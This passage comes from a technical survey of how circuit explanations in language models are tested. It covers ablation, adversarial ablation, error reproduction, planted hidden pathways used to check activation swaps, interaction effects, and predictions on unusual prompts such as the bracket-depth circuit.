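The results may also depend on the choice of ablation. Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori writes that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. One commenter had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits than zero ablation. The models were also very small, and the 100 runs aren't fully independent because they shared pruning settings tuned for the same model and task.

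Drori didn't test Gao and colleagues' own circuits, or report removing the pruned circuits from the intact models, as Gao and colleagues did with theirs. A circuit for the second rule would probably fail that necessity test, because removing it would leave the larger contribution from the first name in place. Drori ranked nodes by how much ablating each one hurt performance on the task, and found that the circuits left out many of the most important nodes. But some of those nodes may only supply a constant offset that keeps later activations in their normal range.

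The results show that this kind of pruning can produce wrong circuits that pass ablation tests, but not how many published circuits are wrong. Drori says the results have little bearing on whether training sparse models is worthwhile.

### Letting an adversary choose the ablation

Another commenter had seen the same problem in other work and proposed a stricter test. An adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, rather than ablating all of them, and tries to make the loss as high as possible.

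To see why this is stricter, suppose three components affect the right answer's logit. A adds 3, B subtracts 3 and C adds 1. A researcher claims that C is the whole circuit.

| Ablated | Total |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| A and B | 1 |
| B only | 4 |
| A only | −2 |

A wrong circuit can pass an ablation test if it leaves out two components, A and B, that both matter but whose effects cancel. Ablating everything outside the circuit removes both effects, so the total is unchanged and the circuit passes. An adversary would ablate only A, and the model would then get the answer wrong.

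In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which the model uses. They then searched in two ways for the pieces the model needs to continue "The princess lost" with "her". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One search scored circuits with all other pieces fully removed. The other scored them with the rest removed by varying amounts, chosen either at random or adversarially.

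| How the search scored circuits | Pieces kept | All others removed | Random amounts removed | Adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All others removed | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit does extremely well on the usual test. It even works on a new prompt, "The lady lost", and random removal didn't reveal a problem either. But its probability of 0.895 is well above the model's 0.586, which suggests that it leaves out whatever makes the model give other words more probability.

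A second example is harder to dismiss. The full model continues "< u , v" with ">" at a probability of 0.547, and removing the relevant attention pieces in the second of its four layers lowers this to 0.015, so those pieces are clearly necessary. Yet when Bushnaq and colleagues removed them from a circuit of 158 pieces, with everything outside it already ablated, the probability stayed at about 1. By this usual test, the attention pieces would have seemed unnecessary. Under adversarial ablation, the probability fell to 0.021.

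A strong enough adversary can also break a correct circuit by combining small, irrelevant effects that never occur together in practice. The commenter therefore suggested requiring the adversary to choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their full set of pieces withstood about 20 steps of adversarial search moderately well, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. They have no firm rule for how much robustness to require, and suggest asking which ablations a researcher would realistically perform. Failure against an adversary is therefore weaker evidence that a circuit is wrong than failure on ordinary prompts.

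### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

Before these experiments, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differed most from the model's. The published circuits for indirect objects and Python documentation failed on those prompts. In the same year, Miller and colleagues tested both circuits more precisely and found them much less faithful than reported.

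*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separates the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong, then counts how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 indirect object prompts. The table shows the agreement for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand and for circuits from three automatic methods, which all select circuits for matching the model's output distribution rather than for giving the right answer.

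| Circuit | Mean ablation: model right | Mean ablation: model wrong | Resampling: model right | Resampling: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With two possible answers, a coin toss would reproduce half of the model's errors. Most of these circuits reproduce fewer because they give the right answer where the model gives the wrong one. An overall average doesn't show this. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit agrees with GPT-2 on about 98.8 per cent of all prompts, but a program that always gave the right name would agree on 99.1 per cent. Circuits reproduce more errors under resampling, but some of that gain comes with less agreement when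 the model is right, so both columns are needed to interpret either.

A circuit might fail to reproduce the model's errors only because the model was nearly undecided when it made them. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched each error with a right answer on which the model was equally undecided. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit still reproduced 94.9 per cent of the right answers but only 14.8 per cent of the errors.

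The Python documentation task gave more mixed results. If a function takes the arguments `path`, `user`, `size`, `color`, `shape` and `mode`, and its documentation so far describes `size` and `color`, the model should name `shape` next. A four-layer transformer without MLPs gets about 35 per cent of these prompts wrong when choosing among 14 names. Under mean ablation, the published circuit of eight attention heads matched 77.1 per cent of the model's right answers and 35.8 per cent of its errors. Under resampling, it matched 47.2 per cent of the right answers and 38.9 per cent of the errors. The smaller gap under resampling isn't an improvement, because it comes mainly from matching fewer right answers. Under mean ablation, a larger, automatically found circuit matched 65.6 per cent of the right answers and 69.4 per cent of the errors, so poor agreement on errors isn't inevitable.

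Zhang and colleagues also used science questions and subtraction problems from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For Gemma-2 on the harder science questions, 38 per cent of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. With 1 per cent of the connections, the circuit still matched 80.3 per cent of the model's right answers but only 54.4 per cent of its errors, so a shortage of errors can't be the only cause of the gap. Nearly undecided answers explained more of the gap here than in the indirect object task. For Llama-3.1 on the same questions, with 2 per cent of the connections, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0 to 46.7 per cent when they were matched to errors by how close the model was to undecided. Agreement on errors was higher, at 54.9 per cent.

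To find what the circuit found by hand was missing, the team searched for attention heads to restore at particular token positions. They chose 63 additions and tested them on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model on these errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3 per cent. A fixed bias towards the repeated name raised it to only 20.4 per cent, with the same fall in agreement on right answers.

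Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence. In "Courtney gave a bone to", the word "bone" shouldn't affect who receives it, and the original hypothesis didn't include any such effect. But when the researchers replaced these heads' information about the object with information from a prompt with "snack" instead, the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

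Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary test but not a sufficient one. It isn't sufficient because, in one of their own results, adding a fixed correction to each answer's score raised a Qwen circuit's agreement on errors from 38.5 to 62.8 per cent without recovering any mechanism. Whether the test is necessary depends on what the hypothesis claims to explain. If it explains how GPT-2 finds the right name, it can be true even if unrelated words sometimes override it, but if it explains how GPT-2 chooses between the two names, it has to account for "bone".

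### Which failures would a swap catch?

The nonsense circuit and the six-piece circuit arose from optimising circuits for the same score later used to certify them. The same is very probably true of the circuits for the second-name rule, although the chosen training prompts could not distinguish between the two rules. The missing errors have a different cause, because the circuit found by hand misses them too.

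Geng and colleagues repeated their comparison of equally large circuits, this time using circuits found by automatic methods. On four tasks, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness under resampling in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. Most of the losses were small, averaging one or two percentage points. In 100 persistent cases, they restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, which reversed the ranking in 96. Allowing up to 50 attempts per case made reversals easier to find, but each reversal also had to hold on new prompts.

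A swap in the unpruned model would show that the second-name circuit is wrong. The base prompt could be "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", with "mia" replaced by "alex" in the source prompt. The model should answer "him" to both. The activation that supposedly carries the second name's gender is then copied from the source run into the base run. If the model picks the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name, it should now answer "her", which neither run gives. If it matches the pronoun to the first name, it should still answer "him". The same swap inside the pruned circuit would produce "her" and appear to confirm the wrong rule.

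Swaps would also expose the two nodes whose roles changed seriously, because their activations in the original model don't carry the information that the circuit assigns to them. And swapping gender wouldn't make the original model alternate between "is" and "when".

The missing attention step is harder to detect this way. Moving the gender information at the name from one prompt to another should change "he" to "she" whether the head finds the name or averages over all tokens. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would also have to change where the head attends. Swaps between prompts that the model answers correctly could all succeed without revealing the influence of "bone". To find it, the researcher would have to swap information that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis, on prompts where the model makes mistakes.

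## Do successful swaps use the model's own pathways?

Pruning can find a circuit that passes ablation tests even though the model doesn't use it. Similarly, a swap may produce the predicted answer through a hidden pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues expect this to be possible in most MLP layers, while Wu and colleagues doubt that it explains many real results. Experiments on ordinary models could not resolve this disagreement, because nobody knows for certain which pathways a swap has used.

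In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to pretrained models. They could then switch the pathways off, repeat a swap and see whether the answer changed. They tested GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, including smaller checks and runs on unmodified models.

### Planting a hidden pathway

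The benchmark has two tasks. In the agreement task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The base and source prompts differ only in the number or gender of the subject. Liu and Chen kept the prompts that the model answers correctly by more than one logit, then built each test like this:

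1. Choose the site of the swap, which is either the subject's token or the last token, at a certain layer.
2. Choose a later MLP layer and a direction u in its input at the last token.
3. Run all the benchmark prompts and record the largest value that the input x reaches along u.
4. Add a unit that outputs max(0, u · x − b), where b is slightly above that largest value. The unit is therefore zero on every benchmark prompt.
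5. Connect the unit to the answer, so that going one standard deviation past b changes the logit difference by about 3.
6. Plant 24 such units and check that the model's decisions on the benchmark prompts are the same as before.

Half of the units use directions along which the input normally varies a lot, so an exaggerated version of an ordinary change can activate them. The rest use directions along which it hardly varies, like the dormant neuron in Makelov and colleagues' construction. The pathways come in four families:

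| Family | How the pathway affects the answer | What is unusual when it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly, through the new units | Units that are normally zero |
| Hijack | Through one existing neuron | That neuron's value |
| Distributed | Through 64 existing neurons | The neurons' values |
| In-range | Through 128 existing neurons, each held within its normal range | Only the combination of values |

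After every intervention, the researchers compare the output with the pathways on and off. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it gives the predicted answer only with the pathways on. A looser label, "pathway-dominated", covers cases where the pathways supply more than half of the margin between the two answers. Suppose "she" leads by 2.0 logits with the pathways on and by 0.8 with them off. This case is pathway-dominated because the pathways supplied 1.2 of the 2.0 logits, but it is not a wrong-mechanism success because the model would have written "she" without them.

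The benchmark's interventions include swapping whole activations, swapping along directions learned by DAS, and adding the average difference between two groups, at up to five times its natural size. Many of these interventions are deliberately extreme, so the share that succeed through the wrong mechanism does not show how often this happens in practice.

### Distance from natural activations

Checking whether an altered activation looks unnatural may not catch wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen evaluated several measures of distance from natural activations by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In GPT-2, the AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.47 for both the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat surface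 fitted through the 30 nearest. The wrong-mechanism successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, plausibly because a planted pathway lets a small change to the activation change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

On the gender task, the second measure also averaged below 0.5 for every family in the three larger models. On the agreement task, it reached 0.60 in Pythia-6.9B, which is still weak. A third measure, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, did better in GPT-2, at 0.60 to 0.82. But none of the distance measures worked reliably across tasks and families.

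Distance measures also produce false alarms. Liu and Chen tested detectors on a small artificial network, setting each one to catch 90 per cent of the harmful interventions. At that setting, the distance measures flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the interventions whose unnatural part had no effect on later layers.

For swaps of a whole activation, distance from natural activations at the swap site can't show whether the model is using its own pathways. The inserted vector comes from an ordinary run, so that distance is zero. Any conflict the vector causes arises later, when the network combines it with information from the base prompt.

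### Clamping the later neurons

The alternative is to look at what happens after the swap. Liu and Chen first record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token on ordinary prompts, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1 per cent of values at either end. They then repeat the swap while forcing each neuron back into its range for the answer that the swap produced. They clamp one layer at a time, so every layer receives the corrected output of the layers before it. The score is

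score = max(0, margin after the swap − margin after clamping) / typical margin

The margin is the logit of the answer given after the swap minus the logit of the other answer. The typical margin is the median margin on ordinary prompts. A score of 1 means unusual activity supplied as much support as the model normally has for its answer.

Suppose the typical margin is 2.0 and a swap produces a margin of 2.5 in favor of "she". The invented cases below differ in what the later neurons do.

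| Later neurons | Margin after the swap | Margin after clamping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All behave as in ordinary "she" runs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| One neuron is at 4 but normally stays below 1, and each unit of its activity adds 1 to the margin | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two neurons have ordinary values that never occur together, and the combination adds 3 to the margin | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

In the second case, clamping lowers the neuron's activation from 4 to 1, which removes 3 logits and changes the answer back to "he". The third swap depends just as much on something the model never does, but the test can't detect it because every neuron is within its range.

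The results follow the same pattern. The table gives the AUROC of the clamping test among successful interventions. The "single neurons" columns cover the silent, hijack and distributed families.

| Model | Gender: single neurons | Gender: combination only | Agreement: single neurons | Agreement: combination only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.89–0.93 | 0.65 |
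| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82–0.87 | 0.60 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.64 |

The high scores for the three easier families are less impressive than they look. Clamping a silent unit sets it to zero, which is almost the same as switching the pathway off, and the researchers switched the pathway off to decide which successes used the wrong mechanism. These families are therefore mainly a check that the method works at all, as Liu and Chen say. The GPT-2 scores for the agreement task also come from only 14 to 27 wrong-mechanism successes per easier family. The scores are averages over separate experiments, and when the researchers pooled the GPT-2 gender results, the AUROC for these families fell to between 0.68 and 0.77.

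A second version of the test also moves each layer's activations towards the nearest natural ones before clamping, which can correct some unnatural combinations. It scored between 0.48 and 0.90 on the in-range family, so those pathways are still an unsolved problem.

### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. On the gender task, planted pathways from the three easier families dominated 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successful swaps across the four models. In GPT-2, DAS swaps produced the predicted answer on 87 to 91 per cent of examples for these families. That interchange intervention accuracy would look like strong support for the hypothesis, although the model never uses the planted pathways on the benchmark's prompts.

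On the agreement task in GPT-2, pathways of the same families dominated only 0.2 to 7 per cent of DAS's successes. The model's own signal for singular and plural is strong, so a shortcut offered less advantage. In-range pathways were also harder to exploit, and dominated 16.5 per cent of successes on the gender task. The danger depends on whether the shortcut is easier to find than the real mechanism, which a researcher studying an ordinary model can't know beforehand.

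In a stricter experiment, the researchers prevented DAS from using the 32 directions along which activations vary most and the direction it had learned on the unmodified model. In GPT-2, the search still succeeded on 12 to 26 per cent of gender examples for the easier families, and planted pathways dominated every success.

Penalising unnatural activity in later layers helped the ordinary search considerably. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs on the gender task, the penalty lowered the pathway-dominated share of successes from at least 98.5 per cent to below 5 per cent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. It did much less for the restricted search, where pathways still dominated at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes, because that search could not reach the real signal.

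### Swaps in unmodified models

To see whether the problem shown by the planted pathways also occurs in models they had not altered, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to such models. They added the indirect object task for every model except Pythia-1.4B, and counted how many successful interventions scored above 1.

The share was 0.0 per cent for whole-activation swaps in all 11 combinations of model and task. This is the most relevant result for a test such as the name exchange, although the benchmark swapped the full residual stream instead of one head's output. The researchers don't report whole-activation swaps separately for the models with planted pathways, so we can't tell from the benchmark how often such swaps would use a hidden pathway if one existed.

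Other interventions did nearly as well. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of any method's successes scored above 1. Even when the researchers barred DAS from using the four strongest directions on GPT-2's indirect object task, none of its 210 successes scored above 1.

The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where restricted DAS scored above 1 on about 30 per cent of successes on one task (49 of 154 in one setting and 47 of 155 in another). These are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because an unmodified model has no switch to confirm them. A restricted search is also an unusual way to test a hypothesis, since it is designed to exclude the places where the variable is most likely to be. But the result means the low figures for smaller models may not hold for larger ones.

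To measure how much the check misses, the researchers ran it on GPT-2 with planted pathways. It caught 67 to 96 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes in the three easier families, but at most 1.5 per cent in the in-range family. A figure near zero in an ordinary model therefore gives almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of normal values.

The check has other gaps:

- It clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at an earlier position.
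- In the two largest models, it covers only every second MLP layer after the site.
- Later components may compensate for the clamping, which would hide some of the loss.
- The threshold is high. If a swap wins by half the typical margin, unusual activity could supply all of that margin and the score would still be only 0.5.

Wu and colleagues' doubts therefore look justified for hidden pathways that show up in single neurons, at least in small models on simple tasks. The evidence doesn't cover pathways that show up only in combinations of neurons, and there is no reason to think that networks lack them.

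No other group seems to have repeated the benchmark yet. Liu and Chen reran parts of it in GPT-2 with two more random seeds. On the gender task, planted pathways of the easier families again dominated more than 90 per cent of DAS's successes. The exact scores were less stable. When they repeated one experiment with the same seed on different hardware, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the clamping test's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

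### How far apart the two runs are

A swap can also mislead when every pathway involved is the model's own. A component's effect usually depends on what the rest of the network is doing, and a swap changes the component while leaving much of the rest as it was. The relevant distance here is between the base and source runs. This is separate from the distance to natural activations, since two natural activations can be far apart.

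Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two ways to measure a component's effect. A researcher can remove its normal activation from a run on the normal prompt, or restore that activation in a run on an altered prompt:

removal effect = Y(normal run) − Y(normal run, component from altered run)

restoration effect = Y(altered run, component from normal run) − Y(altered run)

interaction = removal effect − restoration effect

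Y is again the logit difference. If the component's contribution simply added to everything else, the two effects would be equal.

Suppose later layers multiply the component's value p by another value q, so that Y = p × q. Both p and q are 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one. Removing p lowers Y from 1 to 0, but restoring p alone has no effect because q is still 0, so the interaction is 1. If p and q instead fall only to 0.5 on the altered prompt, removing p lowers Y by 0.5 and restoring it raises Y by 0.25. The interaction is then 0.25, so halving the changes in p and q cuts it to a quarter of its earlier value.

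Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

|interaction| ≤ change in the component × change in everything that bypasses it × largest curvature of the later computation

The curvature measures how far the later computation is from linear. Where the curvature is zero, the interaction is zero no matter how different the prompts are.

The researchers ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by each effect and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

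| Task | How the altered prompt differs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A word that indicates gender changes | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | A more substantial change | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects | New names, none of them repeated | 0.509 |

Agreement was lower still in larger models, down to 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

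Measuring a head's effect in only one direction can be misleading. Restoring head 9 in layer 9, a Name Mover, raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Restoration can also miss important heads. The altered prompt contains no repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition have nothing to detect when researchers restore them, and eight of the nine ranked outside the top 26. A head that looks unimportant in one direction may therefore be essential in the other, so researchers who get a weak result from a swap should also try the reverse.

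Choosing very similar prompts keeps interactions small but can hide part of the mechanism. When the names only switched places, all four heads that detect the repeated name by induction dropped out of the top 26, although one of them had ranked second when the prompts used new names.

Interactions also affect the ablation of whole circuits. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit lowered GPT-2's logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by about 1.1 when the circuit's activations had been replaced. A faithfulness score measures only their effect when the circuit is intact. Researchers often check their methods on programs compiled into transformers, where this problem is easy to miss because 99 of the 129 programs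 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined had essentially no interactions.

Changing a model's answer with a very large intervention also doesn't show that the intervention recreated the state the model normally uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its answer. In the two models tested, these vectors were about 77 and 26 times as long as a typical natural change. At natural size, steering had almost no effect, whereas patching the natural activation through all later layers produced the target answer on every prompt.

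### Interactions that single swaps can miss

Swapping one component at a time may not reveal an interaction at all. Kadu and colleagues consider two components, A and B, where B receives A's output. Suppose that both are normally 0 and that B copies A unless an experimenter sets it directly. Here are two possible rules for the output:

rule 1: output = A + B

rule 2: output = A + B + A × (B − A)

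| Experiment | A | B | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1 and let B respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The extra term in rule 2 is zero whenever A is 0 or B equals A, which covers every swap of a single component. So only the experiments that control both components can distinguish the rules. For straight-line connections and rules with terms up to the third degree, single swaps leave 30 per cent of the dimensions of the space of possible rules untested with two components, and 71 per cent with five.

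In 185 runs on real networks (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B), Kadu and colleagues found that B didn't follow A exactly, so single swaps could always detect such differences to some degree. But in 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction term was more than ten times as large when they changed both components as when they changed one. This shows how visible an interaction would be, but it doesn't show that the models contain one.

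Testing a two-step hypothesis therefore requires some swaps that change both steps, as the exchange of names and values does in the Python example. Separate swaps could show that the label and the type each affect the answer, but changing both together tests whether the model combines them as the hypothesis predicts.

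## Can unusual prompts test a circuit without changing activations?

Hidden pathways and conflicts between runs are a problem for swaps because a swap changes activations partway through the model's computation. A more cautious test is to use the circuit to predict what the model will do on a prompt outside the task distribution, then run that prompt without changing any activations.

Predictions of specific mistakes are the most informative. A model that has learned a task gets most prompts right whatever algorithm it uses, so its right answers are easy to predict, but a particular wrong answer is usually harder to predict without knowing how the model works.

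### A circuit that measures depth by averaging

Gao and colleagues made two such predictions from the circuit their sparse model uses to close lists. In Python, a flat list such as `[1, 2, 3` ends with one bracket, and a nested list such as `[[1, 2, 3` ends with two. The circuit decides between `]` and `]]` in three steps:

1. **Detect.** The token `[` activates three channels of the residual stream. Head 125 in layer 2 adds them up in a single value channel, which is therefore active at every open bracket.
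2. **Average.** This head's queries are nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it attends about equally to every token so far. It writes the average of the bracket signal to channel 1249 of the residual stream.
3. **Apply a threshold.** Head 80 in layer 4 uses this average as its query. If the query is weak, nearly all the head's attention goes to an attention sink and it outputs almost nothing. If the query is strong, the head attends to the real tokens and pushes the model towards `]]`.

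An average is a poor measure of depth because it depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. To see the consequences, suppose each open bracket contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0. Suppose also that head 80 scores the real tokens at 200 times the average and the sink at 15. If we treat the real tokens as a single competitor to the sink, their share of the attention is

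attention = 1 / (1 + e^(15 − 200 × average))

This passes 50 per cent when the average reaches 0.075. The numbers are invented, but they show how both mistakes arise:

| Prompt | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention | Predicted answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | 1% | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 99% | `]]` | `]]` |
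| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | 1% | `]` | **`]]`** |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 25 | 0.080 | 73% | `]]` | **`]`** |

Doubling the length of the nested list halves the signal, so the list looks flat. The stray bracket in the comment makes a flat list look nested, because the averaging head includes the bracket in its average even though Python ignores comments.

Both mistakes occurred. A comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and very long nested lists made it write `]`. Gao and colleagues say that the long-list attack works on the unpruned model. For the comment attack they write only "the model", which presumably means the same one. The errors on long lists also followed the value of channel 1249 closely, as expected if the diluted average causes them.

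The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues correctly conclude that the weakness isn't unique to sparse models. But the result doesn't show that dense models also average their brackets, since a model could lose track of a long list for other reasons.

### What the two mistakes leave open

Other algorithms make some of the same mistakes. One rival keeps a running total, adding 1 for each open bracket and subtracting 1 for each closed one. Another keeps the same total but gives less weight to brackets further back. The table shows what each would write:

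| Prompt | Average of open brackets | Running total | Total that fades with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | `]]` | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | `]` | `]]` | `]` |
| Short nested list after a long comment without brackets | `]` | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[x]` | `]]` | `]` | `]` |

The first two rows are the attacks that Gao and colleagues ran. Together they rule out the plain running total but not the fading one. The last two rows are predictions for prompts that would distinguish the fading total from the average. In the third row, the comment dilutes an average but leaves the list's own brackets close to the end. In the fourth, the closing bracket should cancel the opening one unless the model counts only opening brackets, as the published circuit does.

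No prompt can distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same answer. In the bracket circuit, for example, one attention head in layer 3 does essentially the same averaging as the head in layer 2, and another copies the layer-2 result, so channel 1249 receives the signal more than once. Gao and colleagues simplified their description by removing layer 3 and scaling up layer 2 to compensate. Only an intervention could provide evidence that this simplification was legitimate. Replacing layer 3's contribution to the channel with a linear function of layer 2's raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.004.

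### When the model does better than its circuit predicts

A failed prediction can be just as ambiguous. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for indirect objects discards every name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this can't work. One format adds "Mary was happy" to the sentence about John and Mary's trip to the store, before "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so discarding them leaves no name to output. In another format, Mary occurs three times and John twice, so an algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name would answer "John".

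GPT-2 small still gave "Mary" a higher logit than the wrong name in both new formats. The table gives the average logit difference between the right and wrong names on 200 prompts per format, for the full model and for the original circuit with everything else ablated.

| Format | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
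| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

A difference of 2.12 corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of the right name, or a probability of 89 per cent when only the two names are considered. The stated algorithm therefore does not correctly describe what GPT-2 does on these prompts.

The circuit's own scores on the new formats are misleading. It appears to perform better than the full model, but Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The original circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names, but not from the second "Mary", which didn't exist in the original format. Evaluating the circuit alone removes the connections it leaves out, so those heads can detect only that "John" is repeated. In the full model, one of the heads that steer attention away from repeated names attends about equally to the two repetitions, but in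 the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". A test with an unusual prompt has to use the whole model, because the ablation itself can produce the right answer on a new format.

GPT-2 could be succeeding by using different heads when both names repeat, so Nainani and colleagues checked by intervening on individual connections. They found that the model used the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections from the second "Mary" and another 10 from the third. With these added, the circuits reproduced a little under 80 per cent of the model's logit difference. The original list of components was therefore largely right for the new prompts, although the three-line algorithm was wrong.

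They only partly explained how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model preferred the right name by 2.83 logits when it came first in the sentence, but by only 1.20 when it came second. This difference may begin in one early head, which attends much more to whichever name came first.

### Different circuits or one mechanism?

A model may use the same mechanism on different prompts even if researchers find different circuits on them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model should then repeat the target. The task was the same in every condition, but the words came from one of four frequency levels, from rare to common, or from a mix. The researchers ran an automatic search for circuits three times in each condition on five Pythia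 models.

The resulting circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits found with words of the same frequency shared on average only 38.5 per cent of their combined connections. Two found with words of different frequencies shared almost as much, 36.6 per cent, so most of the variation came from the search rather than from word frequency.

The researchers then took the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the words used to find the added connections and by 73.3 points on the others. Connections that looked specific to rare or common words were almost equally useful for both. The small advantage disappeared with a different type of ablation, but some of those ablations left the circuits barely working, which made any advantage hard to measure.

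Finding no difference is convincing only if the test can detect differences. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying a word from the prompt or looking up a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method does detect separate mechanisms.

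The paper's swap experiment is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than its high scores suggest. Swapping the residual stream between prompts with rare and common words made the larger models give the source prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time. But the researchers swapped the whole stream at the last position and reported results from the best layer, which was layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By that layer the stream may hold a nearly finished answer, and two different mechanisms could produce answers in the same format.

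These results concern changes in vocabulary, but changing the structure of the prompt may matter more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites 2026 work by Franco and colleagues in which different sentence templates for the indirect object task produced systematically different circuits in three models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change a circuit unpredictably. In image models, a circuit found on photographs of crocodiles on land may work poorly on photographs of crocodiles in water.

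If a circuit's prediction fails on a new kind of prompt, the model may be using a different mechanism, or the search that found the circuit may have missed connections that the model uses on both kinds. Repeating the search on each kind of prompt, then testing each circuit on the other kind, helps to distinguish these two explanations.

### Judging explanations by the failures they predict

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations of models in general should meet this standard. An explanation should be falsifiable, reproducible by others, and able to predict how the model will behave under new conditions. Researchers could then use it to find weaknesses before users do, whereas an ordinary benchmark reveals only the failures its designers thought to include.

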